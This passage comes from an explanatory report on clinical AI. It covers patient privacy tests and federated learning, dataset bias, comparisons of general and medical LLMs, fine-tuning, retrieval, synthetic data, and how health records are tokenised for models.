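The membership test was also reassuring. Tonekaboni and colleagues scored 10,000 patients by the probabilities the model gave to the least expected events in their records. Patients from the training data scored slightly higher than others, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with 1,024 tokens of each patient's history. Classifiers that tried to recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal vectors did no better than chance.

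Patients with unusual records were the most likely to be exposed, so the team also prompted the model with diagnoses and procedures that occur only once in the training data. Two codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, led the model to predict a high probability of a sensitive condition. Both codes already indicate the condition, so this is weak evidence of a leak.

These results cover one model and an attacker who can only send it prompts. Someone with the weights could try more kinds of attack, and training on the same records many times, as Epic did with Comet, generally increases memorisation. The European Data Protection Board concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and left the question to be settled case by case. Under the European Health Data Space, a model that is not anonymous could not leave the secure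 platform.

### Federated learning

Federated learning keeps the records in each hospital and moves the model. In the standard method, federated averaging, a central server sends every hospital a copy of the same untrained model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns the new weights. The server averages them, usually in proportion to the number of patients *n* at each hospital:

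w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

It then sends the averaged model back to the hospitals for another round.

Burkhart and colleagues tried this with 122,251 hospital stays that included intensive care, from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and MIMIC. The hospitals also let them pool the records for comparison, which is rarely possible. Each model used records from a patient's first 24 hours to predict 12 later events, including death, mechanical ventilation and dangerously low blood pressure. The table gives the average AUROC after one pass through the training data, with ten rounds of averaging for the federated model.

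| Test hospital | Trained on its own data | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| MIMIC (Boston) | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.808 |

Federated training performed worse than pooling by 0.011 to 0.024. It needed only five rounds of communication to get nearly all the benefit. But the federated model was no better than the one each hospital could train alone, and in Boston it was worse.

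Pooling data across hospitals improved results only slightly. Five passes over a hospital's own data raised the average AUROC from 0.787 to 0.810, compared with 0.800 for one pass over the pooled data and 0.816 for five. Burkhart and colleagues attribute the small gain to differences between hospitals in patients, treatment and record-keeping, which make outside data less useful.

Small hospitals have more to gain from federated training. A federated model from the other two sites generally beat a local model until the local one had roughly 3,000 training patients. The same may be true of rare diseases, where each hospital has few cases, although the study did not test this. According to Wasi (2026), in *Position*, 260 to 440 million people worldwide live with a rare disease.

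Federated learning does not remove the privacy problem, because the model updates that hospitals share can reveal information about their patients. Melis and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2019) that participants could infer facts about each other's training data from shared updates. Hospitals can encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, or add random noise to them, though the noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

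### Who is missing from the data

Few hospitals share their records, so much public research depends on MIMIC, a dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Any researcher who completes a short training course and signs an agreement can use it. The first scaling study of health records used MIMIC, as did EHRMamba2 and the first Foresight model. Burkhart and colleagues studied three health systems, but they set the bands for "low" and "high" laboratory values from the Boston patients and then applied them in Chicago.

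Boston's patients are not typical even of American cities. Of the study's intensive care patients, 7% of those in MIMIC, the Boston dataset, were African American, compared with 55% at the University of Chicago. A model trained only on MIMIC scored 0.750 at the University of Chicago and 0.769 at Northwestern, while models trained on each hospital's own data scored 0.770 and 0.794. Race cannot explain all of the gap, because Northwestern's share of African American patients was 12%, much closer to MIMIC's, and the gap there was slightly larger. Treatment habits and record-keeping also differ between hospitals.

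The imbalance is wider between countries. Celi and colleagues reviewed clinical AI papers published in 2019 and found that about 41% of the datasets came from the United States and 14% from China (*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, 2022). The large collections of coded records in recent work come from the United States, England, Japan and Taiwan, all rich places with computerised insurance or public health systems.

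Genomic data are even more skewed. *A roadmap to increase diversity in genomic studies* (Fatumo et al., 2022) reported that 86% of participants in such studies worldwide were of European ancestry and 1.1% were of African ancestry, although Africa has about 18% of the world's people. This affects care directly. *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (Martin et al., 2019) found that genetic risk scores, which add up many small inherited effects, were about 78% less accurate in people of African ancestry than in people of European ancestry.

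Records from an entire population would include minority groups, but researchers also have to know who belongs to them. NHS England promoted Foresight partly as a way to study minorities. According to medConfidential, the NHS recorded ethnicity badly before the pandemic and then built a better dataset, but Foresight's builders don't list that dataset among their sources.

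## Whether general models and synthetic data can fill the gap

Developers who cannot get enough patient records can use a general LLM, which is the cheapest substitute. They can also fine-tune such a model on a small amount of clinical text, connect it to guidelines, or use software to generate extra training cases.

In 2023, the evidence favoured models trained on medical data. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared general LLMs, used with prompting alone, with much smaller models pretrained on clinical text. The clinical models, with 345 million parameters, did substantially better, even when fine-tuned on few labelled examples. Pretraining had already exposed them to the shorthand of clinical notes. Jiang and colleagues still favoured specialised models in *Generalist foundation models are not clinical enough for hospital operations* (2025).

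The opposing argument is that textbooks, journals and guidelines already contain most of what a doctor needs to know, and that a very large model can learn it from them. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told the journalist Simon Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that large general models often outperform smaller custom-built ones once the general models can take in specialist text, images or data. Size may not fully explain this, because *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) compared only small models, and the general ones still tended to outperform the medical ones, particularly at answering questions.

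Differences between tasks explain much of this disagreement. Published text contains the answer to a question about a drug dose, but a model has to learn from records to predict whether a particular patient will return to a particular hospital within 30 days.

### General models against clinical products

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of the two positions. The first version appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a much-revised one on 12 June 2026. That version compared three general LLMs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The latter is an LLM attached to UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors use.

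The team drew 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 500 from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders mark against physicians' criteria. The general models did better on both.

The third test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had put to the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. For comparison, the team also tested Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above ordinary search results.

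| System | Average rating (1–4) | Questions refused | Notes of a missing safety warning or similar omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 3 |

All 12 raters ranked the general LLMs above the clinical products, which did no better than a free search summary. However, the gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The raters agreed only weakly about individual answers, although 89–95% of their scores were within one point of each other. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

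OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The raters' written comments support this only in part. They criticised OpenEvidence's answers 13 times for being disorganised, but also 15 times for incomplete clinical content and 12 times for missing safety information. Comments were optional, so these counts are a rough guide.

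### Objections from reviewers and companies

The first version of the study did not include the clinicians' ratings. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer considered the original design circular because OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and an OpenAI model scored highest. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three LLMs from different companies and added the NYU questions. The reviewer objected that those three LLMs were also among the models being tested. The reviewer wanted the clinicians' ratings to be the main evidence, and the researchers agreed.

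Both reviewers also raised the possibility of contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions and answers may have been in a general model's training data. The models ranked the same on the NYU questions, which had never been public.

Unequal access is harder to solve. The general models received their questions through a programming interface, with web search switched on. The clinical products had no such interface, so the researchers typed the questions into a browser, where hidden settings may limit an answer. A reviewer suggested matching the length and format of all the answers. The researchers declined because clinicians see the format too, and a confusing layout is a real fault. They collected some of the clinical products' benchmark answers in autumn 2025 but the general models' answers in February 2026, which may have favoured the general models. For the NYU questions,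 they queried all the systems in February.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. According to Spichak, the company alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its model to build a competing product for their hospital, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and complained that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The team had published its scoring rubric and some of the 100 questions. Withholding the rest keeps future models from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't repeat the test.

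Ghassemi was also concerned that clinicians may rate general models higher because those models write more fluently. Even so, Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that the clinicians' ratings were the most compelling part of the study.

In a later preprint, by contrast, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to general models. None of its authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians. The NYU study's real-world questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a version of GPT, while most of the preprint's questions came from OpenEvidence users. People probably ask each product the sort of question it handles well, so both results may be right for their own users. This fits Rodman's habit of using OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for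 second opinions on difficult cases.

Other comparisons have been close. One reviewer of the NYU study pointed to NOHARM, a test of whether medical recommendations are safe, on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. OpenEvidence has since reported that its new model, Darwin, answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, or two to six fewer correct answers.

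None of these comparisons isolates the effect of medical training data. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also LLMs, their makers keep the design secret, and they differ from general models in size, search, instructions and layout. To test the effect of training data, researchers would need to compare two otherwise identical models, only one of them trained on medical records. The NYU study does show that a hospital cannot assume a product built for medicine gives better answers, but it did not follow any patients. Ghassemi said there was not enough evidence that any of these systems would improve patient outcomes, and Rodman did not necessarily expect a reference tool to do so.

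### Fine-tuning and retrieval

In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), of the company Lightning Rod Labs, fine-tuned a general model on clinical notes without any labels from doctors. They took the notes from 702 admissions in MIMIC-III, the older Boston intensive care database, and split each record at a random point before discharge. An LLM used the earlier part to write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and then used the later part to answer them. This produced 6,900 questions, of which the team kept 500 for testing.

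They used the rest to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen open model gpt-oss-120b. For each question, the model gave a probability *p* that the event would happen. Its reward was log *p* if the event happened and log (1 − *p*) if it did not, so confident mistakes received the lowest rewards. The AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.799, and the average calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.040.

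Fine-tuning clearly helped this model, but GPT-5, with no training on the task, had an AUROC of 0.795 and a calibration error of 0.042. With 500 test questions, the difference between the two models is too small to matter. The adapted model's practical advantage is that a hospital could run it itself. All the notes came from one hospital's intensive care patients, and no clinician checked the labels.

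In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval at the Mayo Clinic. They adapted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer patients' questions after surgery. For fine-tuning, they used 450 questions and answers written by two experts. For retrieval, they split about 360 pages of patient guidance into overlapping passages and used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each question. Three clinicians then judged the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

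| Version | Correct answers to 120 questions about surgery |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 102 (85%) |
| Fine-tuning | 109 (90.8%) |
| Retrieval | 110 (91.7%) |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 116 (96.7%) |

Only the combined version was significantly better than the unmodified model. Fine-tuning and retrieval were practically equal, which favours retrieval when guidance changes often.

The abstract reports a much larger improvement, from 68% to as much as 97.3%, but those figures include 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which the model was supposed to decline. The researchers told only the modified versions to decline them, a problem they acknowledge, and the original answered all 30. The reference answers also came from the same documents that the retrieval system searched, which probably helped it.

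### Training cases that a model writes for itself

Fine-tuning and retrieval both need existing written material. In *RSIMed* (short for recursive self-improvement in medicine), Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own training questions about rare diseases, for which labelled cases are hardest to find.

Each question starts from a real case. A frozen copy of the model searches 57 million passages and question–answer pairs, mostly from Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts, and writes a question and answer based on what it finds. The software then searches again and discards the question if the new passages contradict the answer. The model in training tries each remaining question eight times without seeing the passages. Another copy of the model grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. If all eight get the same grade, the model learns nothing from the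 question, so the software aims for questions that the model answers correctly about half the time.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on real labelled cases and then continued training it in different ways. They tested the model on 2,452 rare-disease cases from MIMIC-IV.

| Model | Share of diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Before any training on the task | 0.334 |
| After fine-tuning on labelled cases | 0.421 |
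| Further training on the same labelled cases | Peaked at 0.463, then fell to 0.133 |
| Further training on a fixed set of generated questions | Peaked at 0.441, then fell to 0.359 |
| Further training on newly generated questions (RSIMed) | 0.516 |
| Best GPT-5.6 setting, with no training on the task | 0.399 |

The model kept improving only when it continued to receive new questions. Training on a fixed set of cases, real or generated, eventually stopped helping. RSIMed also cost about a thirty-eighth as much to run as the best GPT-5.6 setting.

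Much of the improvement still depended on real cases. When the team skipped the first stage and started with generated questions, accuracy rose only from 0.334 to 0.350. The comparison with GPT-5.6 also favours RSIMed, because RSIMed's training and test cases came from the same Boston hospital. The correct answers were based on diagnosis codes, so the model could learn that hospital's coding habits as well as how to recognise disease. Nobody has shown that the gain would carry over to another hospital.

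The generated questions also had faults, and another LLM that audited a sample of the accepted ones judged 84% valid. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, the version trained without the first stage improved slightly, from 0.291 to 0.303. The full version, which was the best at diagnosing Boston's rare diseases, fell to 0.280.

### Synthetic records and AI-written notes

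Synthetic data are records or images that software generates to resemble real ones. Hospitals may be able to share them more freely than patient records, and developers can generate as many as they want. But generating more records does not necessarily add information.

If a rare disease has ten equally common forms, a hospital's records of five patients will include about four of them on average. A generator trained only on these records could write 10,000 new ones with different ages, dates and test results, but it would have no basis for generating the other six forms. A model trained on its output would have thousands of cases to learn from and could still miss most new patients. An LLM trained on case reports may contain information about the missing forms, and RSIMed's searches bring in such outside knowledge. The improvement then comes from the literature, which the synthetic records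 pass on to the model.

Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, compared synthetic and real reports as training data at Emory University. The task was to read a head CT report and record whether any bleeding was fresh, older or mixed. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 reports. In one version the reports were real and GPT-4o labelled them. In the other, GPT-4o wrote the reports, with three real ones as examples each time. Performance was scored by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect.

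The model trained on real reports scored 0.845, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.850. The model trained on synthetic reports scored 0.645, slightly below Gemma's 0.667 without fine-tuning. None of the five synthetic training sizes, from 200 to 2,000 reports, beat the unmodified model, and a second fine-tuning method gave the same result. The test had only 100 reports, with five or six examples of the rarer types of bleeding, but the gap between real and synthetic training data was large and statistically significant.

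GPT-4o was involved in both versions, so AI labels were not the problem. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o writes tidier, more uniform reports than radiologists do, so the model trained on them had no examples of the hedges and odd phrasing in real reports. For a hospital, this suggests using a strong model to label its existing reports rather than to write synthetic ones.

Synthetic images have had better results when developers add them to real ones. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena and colleagues (2024) did this for skin photographs, chest X-rays and microscope slides, and their classifiers became more accurate on data from other sources and for under-represented groups. But they trained their image generators on many real images, which a hospital with a handful of cases does not have.

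AI-written text is also entering medical records without anyone intending it as training data. Many clinicians now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which they then correct. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2023) showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare parts of the original data, which in medicine include unusual symptoms and uncommon diseases. If a draft leaves out a patient's odd remark and the doctor does not restore it, later models cannot learn from it, and any error the doctor misses will be recorded as fact.

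Training on synthetic data does not necessarily make medical models worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided the decline when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Hospitals still have their older notes, and clinicians' corrections add real information to new ones. The risk is greatest for new diseases and drugs, which the older notes do not mention. Hospitals could reduce this risk by recording which sentences software drafted and keeping the clinician's edits.

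### Small models inside the hospital

A hospital that uses a commercial LLM usually has to send patient data to an outside company. Running an open model on its own computers avoids this, but many hospitals can only afford the hardware for a small one. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models were good enough, using French-language records from Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. The published paper, *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), covers six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The team prompted them with instructions only, without examples, fine-tuning or retrieval.

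The models were very good at finding a fact in a long document. The researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur called Jackson in discharge letters and asked the models what colour it was. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.998.

They were poor at most other tasks. The best F1 for finding names, dates and other identifying details was 0.34, while an older and much smaller type of language model, fine-tuned on 3,010 of the hospital's own annotated documents, reached 0.94. One LLM gave the name "John Doe" for every patient. The best F1 for finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy was 0.35. Clinicians who rated suggested diagnoses and treatments for ten neurology patients gave no model a "satisfied" rating on any criterion.

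Two of the six models, from the Meditron3 family, had extra medical training, and they often did worse than the general ones. Clinicians found invented content in 11 of the larger Meditron3 model's 20 English translations of discharge letters. The researchers traced its poor translations to fine-tuning that had cut its outputs off at 1,000 tokens. Because this was a fault in how its developers trained it, the poor translations provide little evidence about the value of medical data.

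These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer small models are better. *MedPsy* (2026) reports high accuracy for models small enough to run on a local device. It also reports that small models trained in the usual way lose the most on tasks that need a lot of medical knowledge. This fits the Lausanne results, since a model can find a dinosaur in a letter without knowing any medicine. In the Emory study, a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o on one narrow task, and the team estimated that a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could both train and run it.

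A hospital can run a large model locally if it can pay for the computers. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run an open model with around a trillion parameters inside its closed network since 14 September 2026, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026). The model searches hospital documents, does calculations and produces files. In tests of 13 tasks, it used the expected tools in all four attempts on 12 of them. The tests did not measure whether the system saved doctors time or improved care.

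## How a patient record becomes input for a model

Software has to convert a hospital's patient record into a sequence of tokens before an EHR event model can use it, and every step of the conversion discards some information. Developers set these steps before pretraining, so this loss of information affects everything the model does afterwards.

### One record, step by step

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, sees a doctor about tiredness on 4 March. A nurse takes her blood before breakfast, and her glucose level is 187 mg/dL. The doctor diagnoses type 2 diabetes and prescribes metformin, 500 mg twice a day. She returns eight months later, on 4 November, with numb feet.

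The software first maps each entry to a standard code. The diagnosis already has one, E11.9. The software usually maps laboratory tests to LOINC, an international list of tests, and drugs to a list such as ATC, which classifies them by active ingredient. Hospitals and countries use very different codes. Sun and colleagues, who combined Taiwanese and American records, give the example of paracetamol, which may have one ATC code in American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwanese insurance claims. A model trained on the raw codes would have to learn about the same drug hundreds of times. Sun and colleagues therefore applied official conversion tables first, then matches proposed by an LLM, and finally software that compares the wording of descriptions. They kept the original codes where they still had no match.

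Mapping a record to standard codes loses detail. The ATC code for metformin does not include the dose, so 500 mg and 1,000 mg get the same code. LOINC has separate codes for a fasting glucose test and for one at any time of day, but a hospital may file both under the general code. The difference matters for this patient, because a glucose level of 187 is above the diabetes threshold for a fasting test (126) but below the threshold for a test at any time (200).

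Discarding detail can also help. In *Representation Before Training*, Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) converted MIMIC-IV to CLIF, a data format that clinicians and scientists designed for intensive care. This cut the vocabulary from 17,752 tokens to 397 and the training data by 71%. Models trained on the converted data did better on four of eight groups of outcomes and worse on two. Predictions of low blood sugar and the start of dialysis were among those that worsened most, so a format that suits most predictions may still be a bad choice for a diabetes clinic.

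Most event models take in a range for each lab result instead of its exact value. For glucose, the software sorts all the results in the training data into ten bins with equal numbers of results and records only the bin. If the top bin starts at 180, a result of 187 and a result of 600, which is an emergency, produce the same token. Lee and colleagues make the same point about potassium. Levels of 5.5 and 7.0 are both too high and would probably share a bin, but 7.0 is much more dangerous to the heart.

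Lee and colleagues tried 20, 30 and 100 bins, as well as bins arranged around the normal range, and none gave a consistent improvement over ten. Two versions of a method that gives the model the number itself did worse in all eight groups, by at least 0.05 AUROC on yes-or-no outcomes. The reason is still unclear. These results are averages over many patients, so they could hide a loss that affects only the few with extreme values.

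The software then has to represent the 245 days between the visits. One method inserts a token for the length of each gap. In a typical scheme, the longest such token stands for six months and the software repeats it for longer gaps, so it records an eight-month gap as either six months or twelve. The other method uses each token's position number, which the model uses to calculate how far apart two tokens are. These numbers normally run 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the software uses the patient's age in days instead, the position numbers of the November tokens are 245 higher than those of the March tokens, and the gap takes up no tokens.

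Finally, the software cuts the sequence to the model's context limit, the largest number of tokens it can take in. Sun and colleagues set theirs at 2,048 and dropped the oldest events first when they fine-tuned the model. Comet's limit is 8,192. The invented record has only about ten tokens, so it fits. But suppose the patient's kidneys later fail and she has dialysis three times a week, with ten coded events each time. That adds 1,560 tokens a year, so an input limited to 2,048 would cover about the last 16 months and would lose her first glucose result and the date of her diagnosis. The average patient in the study by Sun and colleagues has about 1,640 tokens, so the limit mostly affects people who have been ill for a long time.

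| Step | What the model gets | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping to codes | Diabetes without complications, a glucose test, metformin | The dose, the tiredness, perhaps the fact that she was fasting |
| Binning | Glucose in the top tenth | The difference between 187 and 600 |
| Encoding time | A gap token, or positions 245 apart | With gap tokens, the exact interval; with either method, the reason for it |
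| Cutting to the limit | The most recent events | In a long illness, the earliest visits |

Instead of using codes, a developer could write the record out in words for an ordinary LLM, but this takes far more room. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (Kaul, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical code takes 8 to 20 tokens as text. Sun and colleagues also found that text worked less well. For predicting breast cancer, a model pretrained from scratch on codes had an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.887 for the same kind of model pretrained on the codes' names. The second model had memorised the names, so it could easily predict the rest of a name from its first word, and most of the training text taught it nothing about patients.

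### The SickKids experiment

Developers used to choose among these methods mostly by habit. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. The study varied three choices with two options each, giving eight combinations.

A patient record can represent a test and its result as one token ("glucose, top tenth"), called joint encoding, or as two ("glucose", then "top tenth"). It can represent time by using the patient's age in days as the position number or by adding tokens for the gaps between events. It can include only a test's result, or it can list the order, the taking of the sample and the result as separate events.

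The team pretrained one foundation model for each combination on the records of about 2 million patients. All the models had the same core of 115.6 million parameters. They then froze the weights, used each model to turn a patient's history into a vector, and fitted a simple regression to the vectors for each of 74 tasks. The tasks included predicting transfusions, abnormal laboratory results and readmission within 30 days. The team repeated the test on adults in MIMIC-IV, where 13 of the tasks were possible.

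| Choice | Better option | Tasks won, of 74 | Average AUROC gain | Computing work in pretraining | AUROC gain on Boston adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Test and result in one token | 73 | 0.008 | 39.5% less | 0.008 |
| Time | Age in days as position | 71 | 0.007 | 9.6% less | 0.002 (not significant) |
| Workflow | Order, sample and result | 64 | 0.007 | 35.6% more | Under 0.001 (not significant) |

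Joint encoding brings consistent but small gains, at most about eight more correctly ranked pairs of patients per thousand. The case for it is strong mainly because it also reduces computation by more than a third.

To find out why joint tokens did better than split ones, Guo and colleagues removed all the test results and left only the codes. The two encodings then did equally well. Putting the results back improved the joint version by 0.009 and did not improve the split one. With split tokens, "top tenth" means high blood sugar after a glucose code and poor kidney function after a creatinine code, and the model has to learn every such combination from the data. Joint tokens make this unnecessary. A very large model with enough records might learn the combinations from split tokens, but hospitals rarely have that many records.

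Lee and colleagues found much the same in adults. They trained 156 models on MIMIC-IV, and joint tokens with ten bins did significantly better than split tokens in six of the eight outcome groups. Among the yes-or-no outcomes, only dangerously high potassium was predicted less well. According to their review of earlier work, Comet uses split tokens, so switching to joint tokens may improve it with little effort. Neither team tested this, because both used vectors and simple regressions, while Comet simulates a patient's future.

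The result for time is weaker than 71 wins out of 74 suggests. Guo and colleagues also trained a model that had only the order of events. Using age as the position number beat this model by 0.003, while using gap tokens did worse than it by 0.003. About half of age's advantage over gap tokens therefore came from gap tokens making the model worse. Most of the SickKids tasks concern the next few days in hospital, when a gap of eight months some years ago may not matter much. For predicting breast cancer a year ahead, Sun and colleagues found that removing gap tokens, their model's only measure of elapsed time, lowered the AUROC from 0.918 to 0.903.

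The transfer to Boston was a hard test because about 70% of the codes there did not exist in the SickKids vocabulary. The best SickKids model still had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for the best model pretrained in Boston. Joint encoding kept its full advantage. The time method lost its advantage, probably because the Boston patients were much older, with a median age of 54 in the test group compared with 7 in Toronto. Events at age 54 have position numbers near 20,000, and training data from a children's hospital contains very few above about 6,600.

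The workflow result is harder to interpret because MIMIC-IV does not record the separate stages of a test. The experiment could only test whether learning about those stages from Toronto records helped with records that lack them, and it did not help. Guo and colleagues also think that the pattern of orders and results reflects local practice.

### What the record leaves out or gets wrong

Even a perfect conversion would preserve errors in the record. In November, the patient's numb feet suggest nerve damage from diabetes, which has its own code. But the clinic may reuse E11.9, diabetes "without complications", because it is already on file and is enough to support the bill. The model then receives a diagnosis that wrongly excludes complications.

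Hospital staff typically assign diagnosis codes at discharge, and in MIMIC-IV the codes have no time attached. For this reason, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, left them out when they predicted deaths using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Otherwise, the model might have used a diagnosis that doctors made a week after the prediction. An earlier version of their model did include the total length of the stay, which is also unknown at the time of prediction. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.834, although another change made at the same time may explain part of the drop.

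Clinicians often start a new note by copying an old one, so a November note may still list metformin twice a day even if the patient stopped taking it in June because it made her sick and never mentioned it. In *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, Štajduhar (2026) also describes a patient who stops a medicine without the record changing, and adds that a patient may never have mentioned a symptom.

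The eight-month gap might mean that the patient was well, or that she went to another clinic whose records the hospital doesn't have. Sun and colleagues note that many datasets record only part of each patient's care. MIMIC-IV, for instance, covers mainly emergency and intensive care. Their Taiwanese data come from the national insurance system, which would normally include claims from the other clinic. The same gap is therefore better evidence of good health in the Taiwanese data than in the records of a single American hospital.

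Missing tests are the most difficult case, because doctors rarely record why they didn't order one. Nobody measured the patient's glucose in November. The doctor may have been satisfied that her diabetes was under control or may have run out of time, but the tokens are the same either way. A model can still learn from the absence, since doctors at any one hospital tend to skip a test for similar reasons, but what it learns may not hold at another hospital.

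Uddin and colleagues compared how often certain measurements were recorded for patients in Boston and for patients from 205 American hospitals in eICU, a public intensive care database. In the first 48 hours, 24% of the Boston patients had a troponin result, compared with 5% of the eICU patients. The figures were 68% and 36% for lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, and 99% and 65% for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of how conscious a patient is. Some of the difference may come from how the databases collected their data rather than from doctors' decisions. Among the eICU patients, the model's AUROC was 0.852 for those with a coma score and 0.775 for those without one. These two groups also differed in other ways, so the missing score may not fully explain the gap.

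### From one hospital or country to another

Sun and colleagues report the most encouraging transfer results for a foundation model. They fine-tuned their model, EHR-FM, to predict 11 cancers and diseases of the heart and blood vessels a year ahead. The table gives averages for the largest version (2.4 billion parameters) and for LightGBM, the stronger of two conventional models. LightGBM uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones.

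| Patients | Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | EHR-FM | 0.922 | 0.353 | 41.5% |
| United States | LightGBM | 0.858 | 0.253 | 24.9% |
| Taiwan | EHR-FM | 0.950 | 0.757 | 73.6% |
| Taiwan | LightGBM | 0.934 | 0.468 | 46.3% |

EHR-FM beat LightGBM in both countries, but both models did better in Taiwan. More complete records could be one reason. AUPRC also depends on how common each disease is in the test group, so its values are not directly comparable between the countries.

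These figures do not show transfer, because the model had already trained on data from both places. The experiment with different mixtures of records gives better evidence. On the American tasks, the version pretrained only on Taiwanese records had an average AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.884 for a model with no pretraining. All versions in this comparison used the mapped codes, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the mapping.

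EHR-FM was also tested on EHRSHOT, the public set of Stanford records. Before mapping, more than 20% of the codes in EHRSHOT did not match the model's vocabulary. With a small number of labelled Stanford patients, EHR-FM mostly beat CLMBR, which is similar in size to the smallest version of EHR-FM and was pretrained on 2.57 million of Stanford's own patients. SickKids had a much worse result in Boston, where most of the codes were missing from the model's vocabulary. The two experiments differ in many ways, but both suggest that a hospital should first check how much its codes overlap with a model's vocabulary.

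Two studies of models much smaller than foundation models show how transfer can fail, and the problems they describe apply to any model that learns from records. Uddin and colleagues trained a model with about 223,000 parameters on 14,172 intensive care stays in Boston. This event-graph model represents each patient as a network of tests and results. They then applied it unchanged to 54,696 stays in 205 outside hospitals.

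| Model | AUROC, Boston 2020–2022 | AUROC, 205 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Event-graph model, old encoding | 0.846 | 0.699 |
| Event-graph model, new encoding | 0.896 | 0.809 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.903 | 0.819 |
| Logistic regression | 0.887 | 0.729 |

The old encoding gave the model summary figures for each vital sign and laboratory test but did not label which measurement they described. The model could tell a heart rate from an oxygen level only by the size of the numbers. This was a handicap in Boston and a much bigger one in hospitals where the numbers were distributed differently. The new encoding labelled each measurement and scaled it separately. The problem with the old encoding resembles the one Guo and colleagues identified, because a number is of little use to a model unless it is linked to the test it came from. Uddin and colleagues made both changes at once, so they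 cannot say which helped more.

Gradient boosting stayed slightly ahead even after the change, which it had not needed because each of its inputs was already a separate, named column. The logistic regression also had named columns, yet it lost the most performance of the three models with properly labelled inputs, so good labelling alone is not enough. The event-graph model's risk estimates were also too extreme in the outside hospitals, even after a correction based on Boston data, so each hospital would have to recalibrate the model.

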